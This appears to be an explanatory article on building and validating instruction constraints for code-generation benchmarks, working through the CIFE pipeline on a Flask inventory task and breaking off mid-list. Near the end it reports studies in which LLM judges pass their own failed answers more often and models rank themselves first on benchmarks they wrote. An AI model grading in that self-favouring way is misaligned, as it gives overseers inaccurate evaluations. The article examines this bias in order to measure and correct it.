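# Validating constraints in code-generation benchmarks with experts and language models

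## What a code constraint is and what makes one fit for a benchmark

A code-generation benchmark is a set of programming tasks for measuring how well language models write software. Most benchmarks grade an answer by running it against tests. Some also attach constraints to each task, which are explicit requirements on how the model must write the code or how the code must behave. In these benchmarks, an answer that passes every test can still fail if it violates a constraint.

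The task below adapts one that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*, generated automatically. A function receives a list of pairs, each holding a student's name and a mark. It must add up the marks for each name and return the name with the highest total, together with that total. Four constraints apply:

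- Do not use the built-in function `max`.
- Use a list comprehension (Python's compact way of building a list).
- Raise a `ValueError` if the list is empty.
- Put type annotations on every parameter and on the return value.

A model might answer:

```python
def top_student(records: list[tuple[str, int]]) -> tuple[str, int]:
    if not records:
        raise ValueError("no records")
    names = {name for name, _ in records}
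    totals = [(sum(m for n, m in records if n == name), name)
              for name in names]
    total, name = max(totals)
    return name, total
```

Given marks of 90 and 122 for Juan Whelan, 88 and 84 for Sabah Colley and 7 for Peter Nichols, the function correctly returns Juan Whelan and 212. It uses a list comprehension, rejects an empty list and includes its annotations. But it also calls `max`, which no test of its output would reveal.

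Some constraint violations do harm, though breaking a ban on `max` does not. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) gives the example of a model writing code to register new users of a website. The code runs but stores every password in plain text, although the instruction required bcrypt hashes (a scrambled form that an intruder cannot easily reverse). Users also seem to care whether models follow constraints. In *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a mix of test results and constraint-following matched coding models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers, better than either measure alone.

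### The parts of an item

One entry in a benchmark is an item. Its task text describes the problem, usually with a function signature and some sample inputs and outputs, and its constraints come on top. (Huang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues call them "instructions".)

A checker determines whether an answer meets a constraint. For the ban on `max`, it can be a short program that parses the code and searches for the forbidden call. For the `ValueError`, it can be a test that calls the function with an empty list. When a simple program can't check the constraint, benchmark builders use another language model. Ordinary functional tests separately check whether the code performs the task.

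The reference solution is an answer that meets every requirement at once, and it mainly serves to prove that such an answer exists. Huang and colleagues build theirs step by step. Each time their system adds a constraint, a language model must rewrite the current solution, and the constraint is kept only if the new version passes the functional tests and every checker so far. Some benchmarks omit some of these parts. Gunnu and colleagues, for example, run no tests and have a language model grade both correctness and constraints.

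### Atomic, practically relevant, verifiable

A badly worded constraint spoils a benchmark item even when the rest of the item is sound, so builders screen constraints before using them. Three criteria recur in this screening, under various names. The examples in this table come from the scoring guide that Gunnu and colleagues wrote for their reviewing model, and they illustrate the lowest and highest scores on a five-point scale.

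| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | "Raise ValueError for invalid input." | "Return a float and raise ValueError for invalid input." |
| Practically relevant | "Raise ValueError if the input DataFrame is empty." | "Avoid using global variables." |
| Verifiable | "The function must return a list of integers." | "The code should be intuitive and clean." |

A constraint is atomic when it states exactly one requirement, which code can meet or break independently of the others. The failing example states two requirements, returning a float and raising an error. Code that does the first but not the second is only partly correct, so a checker that can only return yes or no will misreport it either way.

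Some constraints depend on others, however. One of Huang and colleagues' constraint templates requires a function with a given name, and another sets how many parameters a named function takes, so code that omits the function violates both. *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) records which constraints depend on which and computes an extra score that credits a constraint only when its prerequisites are also met. Constraints can also be split too finely. Dividing "return status 404 for a missing product" into "return a status" and "make it 404" would penalize one omission twice. In *ImReq*, Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues (2026) present a tool that reviews software requirements with a language model, and they list over-splitting among the problems they still have to fix.

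To be practically relevant, a constraint must fit the task and be something working developers ask for, and these two requirements need separate judgements. Programmers often advise against global variables, but Gunnu and colleagues use avoiding them as their example of an off-topic constraint, presumably because most short functions have no need for one. The ban on `max` is relevant to a task about finding the highest total, but few developers would want it outside a classroom. Gunnu and colleagues score only the fit to the task. Zhong and colleagues cover what developers ask for with a principle called "practice grounding", and took most of their candidate constraints from the rules of Ruff, a tool that Python programmers already use to check their code.

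A verifiable constraint is one that a reviewer can settle from the code or its behaviour, without relying on personal taste. Zhong and colleagues are stricter and accept a constraint only if it comes with a deterministic program that returns pass or fail. Gunnu and colleagues also accept constraints that a language model has to judge. This allows useful requirements that no fixed rule captures well, such as that comments explain what each function is for, but the verdict then depends on the model that gives it.

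A constraint can meet any two of these criteria and fail the third, as examples from the student-marks task show. "Every variable name must contain a digit" is atomic, and a few lines of code can check it, but hardly any developer would want it. "Use meaningful variable names" is atomic and developers often ask for it, but two reviewers could disagree about whether `totals` is meaningful enough. "Raise a ValueError for an empty list and annotate every parameter" is reasonable and easy to check, but it isn't atomic because it combines two constraints.

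The rule about digits comes from work by Huang and colleagues, who take constraints that the model in training satisfies too easily and have another language model tighten them until the earlier answer fails. This process produced a naming-convention template that required digits, which was among the ten templates that most often made one of their models fail. Builders who select constraints for difficulty alone should expect more rules like this.

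### The same rules in requirements engineering

Requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a system must do, had such rules before language models wrote code. The international standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which engineers usually cite by its number, 29148. It lists nine characteristics for an individual requirement. As Inthongsuk and colleagues summarize them, a singular requirement states only one capability, a necessary one defines something whose removal would leave a deficiency, and a verifiable one can be confirmed by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering, turns the characteristics into drafting rules. Writers should avoid joining words such as "and" and "unless", and vague adjectives such as "efficient" and "reasonable".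 A benchmark builder could check both rules with a text search, though it would raise some false alarms.

The characteristics "singular" and "verifiable" apply to code constraints almost unchanged, but "necessary" does not. A real project has a customer whose needs a requirement can be checked against. A benchmark task usually has no customer, so its builders must ask what developers in general would want. Necessity is hard to judge even in real projects. Inthongsuk and colleagues treat it as one of three characteristics that nobody can judge from the requirement sentence alone, and their tool reports it as undetermined without project documents.

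ISO/IEC/IEEE make a related distinction between requirements verification, which confirms that requirements are well formed, and requirements validation, which confirms that they define the system the stakeholders intend. By these definitions, checking a constraint for atomic wording is verification, while checking it for practical relevance is validation and needs evidence from outside the item.

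*Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) notes that the standard also has characteristics for a whole set of requirements, such as consistency. Benchmarks need these too. "Use camelCase for every variable" and "use no intermediate variables" are each fine alone, but Huang and colleagues give them as an example of conflicting constraints.

### Strict and soft satisfaction

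Once the checkers have run, there are two common ways to turn their verdicts into a score. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, task i has kᵢ constraints, and the answer to task i meets mᵢ of them. Strict satisfaction is the share of tasks with every constraint met:

$$\text{Strict} = \frac{\left|\{\, i : m_i = k_i \,\}\right|}{N}$$

The top line counts the tasks whose answer meets all of its constraints. Soft satisfaction is the average share of constraints met per task:

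$$\text{Soft} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{m_1}{k_1} + \frac{m_2}{k_2} + \dots + \frac{m_N}{k_N}\right)$$

An answer that meets three of four constraints, like the one above, adds 0.75 to the soft sum and 0 to the strict count.

The gap between soft and strict scores widens as the number of constraints grows. On IFCodeBench, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues built, the since-superseded GPT-5.2 scored 97.7% soft and 96.5% strict on tasks with one to three constraints, but 94.5% soft and 76.8% strict on tasks with seven or more.

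Strict scoring also compounds mistakes in the benchmark. If each constraint has a probability d of being defective, and defects are independent, the share of tasks with at least one bad constraint is 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ for k constraints per task. CIFE has seven constraints per task on average, so a defect rate of 2% would leave about 13% of its tasks with at least one bad constraint, and a rate of 5% about 30%. CodeIF, by Yan and colleagues, has roughly 13 per task, so the same rates would affect about 23% and 49% of its tasks.

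The effect on scores depends on the type of defect. If every bad constraint were impossible to pass, a perfect model could reach only 87% strict satisfaction at the 2% rate with seven constraints, while its soft score could still reach 98%. A vague constraint adds noise instead, and an irrelevant one may be graded accurately but test something nobody wanted. Defects probably cluster, since one careless task description can spoil several constraints, and this would make the share of affected tasks lower than if defects were independent. Even so, the margins between leading models are small compared with these possible effects. On the IFCodeBench tasks with seven or more constraints, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus both beat GPT-5.2 by 2.4 points of strict satisfaction.

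### Reviewing items, grading answers, and measuring both

Language models do two jobs in these benchmarks. An LLM validator checks each task and its constraints for defects before anyone uses them. An LLM judge grades the answers of the models under test. A defect that the validator misses stays in the benchmark for every model tested on it. A single error by the judge affects one answer, but a consistent bias can distort a whole ranking.

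Doing one job well is no evidence that a model can do the other, so Gunnu and colleagues measured agreement with human experts separately for each. They used GPT-4o-mini for both. If a model wrongly accepts a vague constraint as decidable, it may later grade answers against that constraint with equal confidence, and nothing in the process would expose the mistake.

The usual measures of a validator are all calculated from one table of counts. Suppose experts have judged 20 of 200 constraints defective and the other 180 sound, and a validator then reviews the same 200.

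| | Defective, per experts | Sound, per experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator flags it | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Validator passes it | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Recall is the share of defective constraints that the validator flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 12 of 30, or 40%. The false-flag rate is the share of sound constraints that it flags, 18 of 180, or 10%. Precision and the false-flag rate both reflect the same 18 errors. Precision is low despite the 10% false-flag rate because sound constraints outnumber defective ones nine to one, so flagging a tenth of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

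Plain accuracy is misleading on such data. This validator agrees with the experts on 174 of 200 constraints, or 87%, but one that flagged nothing would score 90%.

Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The formula is (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The validator flags 15% of the constraints and the experts flag 10%. Two raters flagging at random at those rates would both flag a constraint 1.5% of the time and both pass it 76.5% of the time, so pₑ is 0.78. With an observed agreement of 0.87, kappa is (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa has its own problems when nearly all the ratings are the same.

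Real figures can look much like these invented ones. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 a hundred times on 13 requirements for a robotic manipulator on the International Space Station. Experts had checked each requirement against a set of quality criteria and found a defect in about 26% of the requirement-criterion pairs. The model's median recall was 33%, its precision 48%, its false-flag rate 11% and its accuracy 74%, which is the same accuracy as flagging nothing. These figures may not hold for code constraints, because the requirements concerned hardware and the model worked from a plain prompt without examples. The differences between criteria are more suggestive. The model missed half of the singularity defects in the median run and all of the necessity defects in every run. Singularity corresponds to atomic wording, and necessity is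 the closest criterion to practical relevance.

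## Drafting, splitting and filtering constraints: one pipeline step by step

Many defects enter a benchmark when its builders draft the constraints. CIFE is a useful example because Gunnu and colleagues print the prompt for every step and follow one task through the whole process. They built the benchmark at IBM Research from 1,000 Python tasks in four existing collections. The most, 373, came from McEval-Instruct, a set of applied programming problems, and 265 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They annotated a sample of tasks for recurring kinds of requirement, clustered the results with a language model's help, and settled on 13 categories, such as "Error Handling and Robustness" and "Security and Privacy". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then answered four prompts in turn for each task. A fifth prompt merged the surviving constraints into the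 task text.

### What each prompt asks for

The first prompt gives the model a task, its reference code and the 13 categories. The model must select every category that applies "directly, indirectly, or potentially", including any it has a plausible reason to select. This guards against omissions, since a category missed here produces no new constraints later, but it also admits categories that fit almost any program. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for coding agents, which are models that edit a real software repository over many steps. Its category selector is stricter and avoids categories that apply only in theory to nearly every coding task, because they tend to yield generic constraints.

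Next, GPT-4o-mini extracts the requirements that the task already states. Its prompt contains the pipeline's clearest instruction to make constraints atomic by splitting compound requirements. In the prompt's example, "Raise ValueError if input is None or if it's an empty list" becomes one constraint about `None` and another about the empty list.

Under the third prompt, the model must write 5 to 10 new constraints that are specific, objective and verifiable. In the same response, it must combine them with the extracted ones, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions and ensure the final list covers all the selected categories. A broad selection of categories at the start therefore pushes the model to write something for each one. The output format describes each entry as an "atomic statement", but no separate step checks that it is one.

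The fourth prompt filters the constraints. For each one, the model writes a short justification and then marks it relevant or not relevant. It must reject anything vague, off-topic, overly generic or conflicting. In the body of the paper, Gunnu and colleagues say this stage keeps constraints that are atomic, relevant and objectively verifiable. But atomicity does not appear in the printed prompt, and the model's only verdict is on relevance, so a sentence that combines three demands should pass if all three are on topic.

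Atomicity comes up again only after the filter, when GPT-4o-mini rates the constraints from 1 to 5 on atomicity, relevance and objectivity. The paper sets no minimum score and does not report removing or rewriting any constraint because of a low score, so the ratings, as described, measure the benchmark's quality but do not improve it.

Coding experts helped choose the source collections. Human annotators "contribute" to the filter alongside the model, but the paper doesn't say how many constraints they read or whether they could overrule the model, and nothing in it suggests that anyone read all of the roughly 7,000 constraints. Two professional developers later rated a random sample of constraints, and their ratings averaged above 4.8 out of 5 on every criterion. Human annotators also checked a subset of the grading.

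### The Flask inventory task

The task in the worked example is to write a small web service that manages an inventory of products, each with an id, a name and a quantity. The service must let clients list all products, get one by its id, and create, update or delete one. It must also handle requests for an id that does not exist. The program must use Flask, a Python library for web applications, and Flask-Marshmallow, an add-on that converts between Python objects and formats such as JSON, a common text format for data.

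GPT-4o-mini selected nine of the 13 categories for this task. It then extracted four constraints from the text and wrote seven new ones.

| Candidate constraint, shortened | Origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Use Flask | Task text | Kept |
| Use Flask-Marshmallow for serialization or deserialization | Task text | Kept |
| Handle a product id that does not exist | Task text | Kept |
| Support list, get, create, update and delete | Task text | On neither list |
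| Return JSON from all endpoints | New | Kept |
| Accept JSON input for create and update | New | Kept |
| Return appropriate HTTP status codes | New | Kept |
| Validate input to prevent injection attacks and ensure data integrity | New | Kept |
| Organize the code into a function for each endpoint | New | Removed |
| Include unit tests for each endpoint | New | Removed |
| Provide comments or docstrings | New | Removed |

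(An endpoint is one address and operation that the service offers, such as "create a product".)

The paper lists the candidate covering the five operations neither as kept nor as removed, and does not explain why. These operations are the core of the task, so perhaps the model left them to the separate grade for functional correctness. Two of the nine selected categories, "Data Processing and Transformation" and "Reproducibility and Consistency", produced no constraint, despite the instruction to cover every category.

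The reasons for the removals are also odd. According to the paper, docstrings (short descriptions inside the code) are not objectively checkable for all tasks, yet a few lines of Python can establish whether each function has one. The paper excludes unit tests for tasks that lack a test harness, although a reader could easily see whether an answer includes tests. Both reasons sound like general policies, but the prompt called for a verdict on this particular task. The constraint "prevent injection attacks" remained, although it is much harder to check than the presence of a docstring.

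### Testing the seven survivors

Gunnu and colleagues' rubric gives its lowest atomicity score to a constraint that requires both a return type and an error. By that standard, the final list's rule to use "appropriate HTTP status codes (200/201/404)" should score badly, because it bundles three conditions. A web server uses a status code to report the outcome of a request: 200 means success, 201 means that it created something, and 404 means that it found nothing. The rule is also ambiguous, because the three codes look like a complete set in the final list, but the version used for merging introduces them with "e.g.", which would permit others.

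The rule about missing products has a different problem. The final list says to handle a missing id "gracefully", a word that appears neither in the task nor in the version used for merging. Consider this function from a possible answer:

```python
@app.get("/products/<int:product_id>")
def get_product(product_id):
    product = products.get(product_id)
    if product is None:
        return {"error": "no such product"}
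    return product_schema.dump(product)
```

If the product does not exist, the client receives a readable JSON error and the server keeps running. One reviewer might call that graceful, while another might object that Flask sends status 200 by default, so the client's software will treat the failed request as a success. The reviewers cannot settle this from the word "graceful", but they could if the rule required a 404. The constraint also overlaps with the rule on status codes, which already covers missing products.

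The security constraint is meant to prevent injection and preserve data integrity, but it includes no test for either. An injection attack hides a database command in ordinary input. The task never mentions a database, and a program that keeps its products in a Python dictionary has no database queries to attack. Even with a database, input validation is a weak defence. The usual defence is to send values separately from the query, so that the database never treats them as commands. Gunnu and colleagues word this better in their own user-registration example, which specifies "parameterized SQL queries".

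A smaller defect concerns Flask-Marshmallow. The original task uses the phrase "serialization/deserialization", meaning conversion from Python objects to JSON and back. The slash becomes "or" in the final list and "and" in the version used for merging, so a program that uses the add-on only for serialization satisfies the first version but violates the second.

The rewrites below fix these problems.

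| Kept constraint | Problem | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Use Flask | None | Unchanged |
| Use Flask-Marshmallow for serialization or deserialization | Unclear whether one direction is enough | "Use a Flask-Marshmallow schema to convert products to JSON." "Use a Flask-Marshmallow schema to read product data from requests." |
| Handle a missing id gracefully | Subjective, and overlaps with the 404 rule | Delete |
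| Return JSON for all endpoints | Unclear whether errors count | "Every response, including errors, has a JSON body." |
| Accept JSON input for create and update | Minor: does not say that both must comply | "Create and update both accept product data as JSON." |
| Use appropriate status codes (200/201/404) | Three conditions | "A successful create returns 201." "Every other successful request returns 200." "A request for an id that does not exist returns 404." |
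| Validate inputs to prevent injection and preserve data integrity | Two aims, no test | "Create and update return 400 if `quantity` is not an integer." "If the program uses an SQL database, it passes request values as query parameters." |

The seven constraints become ten, and some of the rewrites specify details that the originals left open. For example, the task does not specify that a bad quantity should produce status 400 (the code for an invalid request), so the builders must choose a rule and state it in the task text to avoid penalizing models for failing to guess it. The SQL rule needs a third outcome besides pass and fail because it does not apply to a program without a database.

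### When to split, and what it costs

In most cases, whether to split a constraint depends on whether plausible code can meet one half while failing the other. *DIALEVAL* (2026), a method that breaks instructions into separate requirements before grading answers, uses two similar criteria. Each requirement must be indivisible, and none may implicitly satisfy another. For code constraints, the procedure could go as follows.

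1. Mark every "and", "or", slash, list and plural noun in the constraint. These are the likely joints.
2. For two parts A and B, sketch code that meets A and fails B, then code that meets B and fails A.
3. If both sketches are plausible, write two constraints. If only one is, then one part depends on the other, and the builders should record that. If neither is, the parts are the same requirement in different words, so keep one.
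4. Don't split a single demand that applies in many places, such as "every response has a JSON body". Say that every place must comply.
5. Read the new constraints together and check that they ask for what the original did.

The status codes need separate constraints because a program can get one right and another wrong. The function above sends 200 for a missing product, but the same program might still return 201 when it creates one. Another program might return 404 correctly but send 200 instead of 201, since 200 is Flask's default. Step 4 limits the splitting. Without it, "every response has a JSON body" would become at least five constraints, one for each operation, and would dominate the score.

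Splitting changes the soft score even when the code stays the same. Suppose an answer fails only the 404 case, as the function above does if the judge accepts its error message as handling the missing id. It meets six of the original seven constraints, so its soft score is about 86%. If the builders split only the status-code rule into its three parts, the answer meets eight of nine, or about 89%. Strict satisfaction is unchanged because the answer fails the task either way.

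The split can also lower the soft score. An answer that gets all three codes wrong scores 6/7, or about 86%, before the split but only 6/9, or about 67%, after it, because status codes now account for a third of this task's soft score instead of a seventh. Builders who want partial credit without the extra weight can count each of the three as a third of a constraint. The answer that fails only the 404 case would then score (6 + 2/3) / 7, or about 95%.

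In practice the strict score may change as well, because judges tend to be lenient with bundled constraints. Zhu and colleagues compared their LLM judge with five senior engineers on 480 checklist items. In 41.2% of the disagreements the evidence was partial, and the judge tended to pass items that the agent had only partly met. Their example is a rule to report changed files, commands run and test results, which bundles three requirements. A similarly lenient judge might pass the bundled status-code rule and give the Flask answer 7/7. It would be less likely to do so if it had to judge the 404 case separately.

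More constraints also mean more verdicts that could be wrong, and under strict scoring one wrong verdict can fail a perfect answer. This is a reason not to split constraints further than the procedure requires. It only weakly supports keeping bundled constraints, because verdicts on those are harder to get right.

### Dependent and duplicate constraints

A program without a create operation can neither return 201 after creating a product nor accept JSON for that operation, so one omission breaks two constraints. CodeIF, by Yan and colleagues, phrases every constraint as an "atomic instruction", to which the answer must be yes or no. It then handles dependencies like these by having a language model list each instruction's prerequisites.

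Their printed example asks for a caching module that discards the least recently used entries, with 14 instructions. Number 1 requires C++, number 6 requires a variable called `cacheSize`, and number 7 gives that variable's type, so number 7 depends on both of the others. The dependency-aware score, which Yan and colleagues call the Rigorous Satisfaction Rate, uses these links. Let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to task i meets constraint j and 0 otherwise, and let Dᵢⱼ be the set of constraints on which j depends. The number of constraints that earn credit in task i is then:

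$$c_i = \sum_{j} r_{ij} \prod_{l \in D_{ij}} r_{il}$$

The score is the average of cᵢ/kᵢ over all tasks, where kᵢ is the number of constraints in task i. Soft satisfaction is calculated the same way, except that it counts every constraint the answer meets. An answer in Java would get credit under the soft score for avoiding `mutable`, a C++ keyword that Java doesn't have. It would get zero under the dependency-aware score, since all the other instructions depend on the use of C++. Across CodeIF, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.8% on soft satisfaction and 68.9% on the dependency-aware score.

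The formula removes undeserved credit but can still penalize one mistake several times. A model that names its class `Cache` when the task requires `LRUCache` fails the instruction that names the class and three others that refer to it, so it can score at most 10/14, or 71%. Builders could instead treat the three dependent instructions as not applicable, which would give 10/11, or 91%. That may be too lenient if the class also lacks the required methods, because the score would then ignore their absence. Neither rule is right for every case, so builders should state which one they use.

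An instruction can have a yes-or-no answer and still not be atomic. Instruction 5 in the caching example requires a for-loop and forbids `while`, and code can easily do one without the other. Instruction 13 lists four properties that the class must have, so a class with three of them gets the same "no" as a class with none. Instruction 10 requires a class named `LRUCache`, and instruction 12 requires a class of that name that implements a given interface, so any code that meets instruction 12 also meets instruction 10. The dependency list records that link, but the soft score still counts the class twice.

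The Flask example contains a similar overlap. If a program crashes when a client requests a missing product, Flask sends the error code 500, and the program fails both the missing-id rule and the status-code rule, scoring 5/7 (71%). Splitting the status codes raises the score to 7/9 (78%), and then deleting the redundant missing-id rule raises it to 7/8 (88%). The third CIFE prompt tells the model to remove duplicates, but these two constraints share almost no words, and GPT-4o-mini kept both. Comparing the code that would violate each constraint, as in step 2 of the procedure, catches overlaps that comparing their wording misses.

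### Contradictory constraints

Contradictions are worse than duplicates because no answer can satisfy both constraints. Many developers return status 204, "no content", after a successful deletion. Suppose a benchmark required that status and also required a JSON body in every response. Each rule would look sensible to a reviewer who read it alone, but a 204 response cannot have a body.

CodeIF is especially at risk of keeping conflicting instructions. Yan and colleagues give GPT-4 a task and a randomly generated list of instructions based on 50 templates, and the model adapts the list to the task. Several templates are direct opposites, such as using and not using a for-loop, or making the same variable a constant and not a constant. The prompt allows the model to modify or delete conflicting instructions, but it repeats the instruction to delete as little as possible. This keeps the lists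 long and the benchmark hard, but it may also leave some conflicts in place. CIFE's filter has no rule to limit deletions.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also found that sampling instructions independently can easily produce contradictions. To prevent this during construction, its pipeline checks each candidate against the instructions already on the list. If no setting of the candidate's parameters fits, the pipeline rejects it and draws another. This works well for templates, where developers can list the clashing pairs in advance, but is harder to apply to free text of the kind CIFE generates.

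Checks on pairs can still miss conflicts among three constraints. For example, a task might ask for the sum of a list but ban loops, recursion, and library or built-in functions. A programmer can obey any two of the bans by using the method that the third forbids, but there is no reasonable way to add up a list of arbitrary length while obeying all three. *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding video, includes conflicts like this on purpose. One instance of GPT-5.6 wrote sets of two or three constraints that are impossible only as a complete set, and a separate instance checked that each smaller subset could be satisfied.

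A pipeline like CIFE's could therefore add a review of the whole list after filtering. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions from company documents, includes a prompt that has a model check the combined list for a logical conflict and identify which constraints to keep if removing some would resolve it. This review takes little effort, but the model's judgment can be wrong. Proving that the constraints can all be met together requires a reference solution that passes every checker, like those of Huang and colleagues. Gunnu and colleagues don't describe building one. In their own benchmark, Zhu and colleagues screen constraints individually for feasibility and concede that this doesn't prove an agent can meet them all at once. They also warn against inferring joint feasibility from stable completion rates, since an agent can finish a task while ignoring a constraint.

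Some conflicts between constraints are intended. Developers may want a small change but accept a larger one if the fix requires it. Zhu and colleagues label such pairs PRIORITY, and the relation passes if the agent upholds the more important constraint. (Their other two labels are AND, for constraints that must hold together, and THEN, for steps that must happen in order.) But their strict score still counts the overridden constraint as a failure, so an agent that resolves the conflict as instructed fails the task. To respect priorities, a strict score would need to mark the overridden constraint as not applicable.

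### What merging can lose

CIFE's last prompt has a model insert the constraints into the original task. The model must find a natural place for each one, paraphrase as little as possible, and keep all of the original text. The models under test then receive one continuous instruction without a separate list.

In the Flask example, the requirement to handle a nonexistent product id appears twice in the merged text. The prompt makes this repetition likely because three of the seven constraints came from the task text, and the model must insert every constraint without deleting anything. Builders could avoid the repetition by inserting only the new constraints.

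The merged text puts the rule on status codes, which covers "each API operation", under the second operation, getting a single product. A reader could reasonably take it to apply only there, although it mentions 201, which makes no sense for an operation that creates nothing. A model that applies the rule only to that operation might not return 201 after a create. The judge would then fail it, because the judge receives the separate list of constraints, where the rule clearly covers every operation.

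The main danger in merging is that the tested model works from one text while the judge grades it against another. If the merge weakens or drops a constraint, every model loses credit for something it was never clearly told. The paper mentions no check for this. Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk by listing the constraints as separate items below a short task description, with related constraints combined into one item. They also compare the grading checklist with the final instruction, follow the instruction where the two differ, and grade only the constraints that it still contains. Builders who prefer continuous text could ask someone who hasn't seen the list to extract the constraints from the merged version, then compare the result with the original list.

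### One model in every role

GPT-4o-mini selected the categories, extracted and wrote the constraints, filtered them and scored their quality. It also judged whether answers followed the constraints and whether the code was correct. The paper doesn't name the model that did the merging. Using one model for so many steps is cheap and consistent, but it makes the later steps poor checks on the earlier ones.

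The security constraint from the Flask task shows how an error could survive when the same model performs every step. Suppose the model treats "validate input to prevent injection" as a precise requirement. It writes the constraint as good practice, then correctly filters it as relevant to a web service. Because of the same error, it may score the constraint as objective, and it might later judge the requirement met because one line checks whether the quantity is a number. Only the writing and filtering are on record for this constraint.

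Suppose three reviews each miss 20% of vague constraints. If their misses are unrelated, fewer than 1% of vague constraints get past all three, but if they all miss the same ones, 20% do. Fresh prompts may help a little. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in text from outside. In CIFE, each stage receives the constraints as input, which should reduce this problem but does not correct a mistaken standard for what counts as precise.

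Models may also favour their own answers when grading. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave twelve judges yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. They measured how often each judge passed a criterion that an answer had failed, and compared the rate for the judge's own answers with the rate for those of unrelated models. On coding problems, most judges made this error more often with their own answers. GPT-5 made it about 20 times as often, even though 97% of its verdicts were right overall. Judges also favoured other models from their own family.

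CIFE tested 14 models. GPT-4o-mini was not one of them, but two other OpenAI models took the top two places. The reasoning model o3-mini met every constraint on 84.0% of tasks, and its large lead may well be genuine. GPT-4o reached 65.6%, against 63.8% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba. A slight bias in GPT-4o-mini toward OpenAI models could account for that 1.8-point gap, although nobody has measured whether it has such a bias on these tasks.

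A language model can bias results by writing a test or by grading it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each create a translation test and grade all three models on it. Each model ranked itself first. The bias was smaller when the translations were graded with an independent metric, so both roles contributed to it. The tests mostly involved languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, where the effect is strongest, so the result may not carry over to Python.

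Using different models for different roles only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, ten such judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones.

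Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. The same approach would suit a constraint filter. Experts could label a few dozen constraints, including bundles such as the status-code rule and untestable aims such as preventing injection. The builders could then test each candidate model on this set before using it as a filter. A model that approves the injection rule in the test will probably approve similar rules in the remaining tasks.

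## Choosing constraints that developers care about

Benchmark builders often use a single question about relevance to check both whether a constraint fits the task and whether developers ask for such constraints. A reviewer can judge fit from the task and the constraint alone, but judging whether developers ask for such constraints requires evidence about developers, which the benchmark item doesn't contain.

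The two differ even on the student-marks task. Some of the evidence in this table comes from *CODEALIGNBENCH*, for which Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) asked 30 developers how they would improve working code.

| Constraint | Fits the task? | Evidence of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate every parameter and the return value | Yes | Among the developers' requests |
| Avoid global variables | Barely | Among the developers' requests |
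| Use `pathlib`, Python's newer library for file paths | No, the task involves no files | Ruff has rules for it |
| Use at most two branches per function | Yes | Ruff has such a rule, but its default limit is 12 |
| Put a digit in every variable name | Yes | None |

A prompt containing the task and the constraint gives a model enough information to judge whether the two fit, but the model can only guess from its training whether developers would want the constraint. In the Flask example, CIFE's relevance filter removed constraints about splitting the code into functions, including unit tests and adding comments. Developers in the study by Mehralian and colleagues made requests of all three kinds. They were reading solutions to contest problems and might have wanted something else from a web service, but the filter had no evidence about what developers want.

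Models have also been poor at predicting which answers developers prefer. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judge models pairs of answers from which a developer had already chosen one. The pairs came from autocompletion, chat and code editing, with about 500 from each. The best judge in each setting matched the developer's choice between 56% and 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those figures exclude pairs on which the judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Some errors were systematic; in chat, for instance, the judges preferred longer explanations of code, while the developers preferred shorter ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier and were comparing answers, not constraints, so a current model might be better at judging which constraints developers want, but benchmark builders should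 test it before relying on it.

Developers also disagree with each other. On a small sample, the majority view of human annotators matched the original developer's choice 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the setting. Demand for a constraint should therefore be measured by how many developers want it, which a yes-or-no label doesn't show.

### Linter rules: VeriCode and SWE-IF

The rules that the software industry already uses are one source of evidence about which constraints developers care about. Zhong and colleagues built VeriCode, a list of 30 constraints taken mostly from Ruff's rules. Their benchmark, SWE-IF, adds these constraints to existing programming tasks. They first released the benchmark as Vibe Checker and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

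Ruff, a linter (code-checking tool), has more than 800 rules. Because it checks only code, the team added some instructions about the surrounding text, then narrowed the pool in three steps.

1. **Scope and relevance.** They merged overlapping rules, preferring broad ones to narrow ones, and dropped rules that matter only in niche situations.
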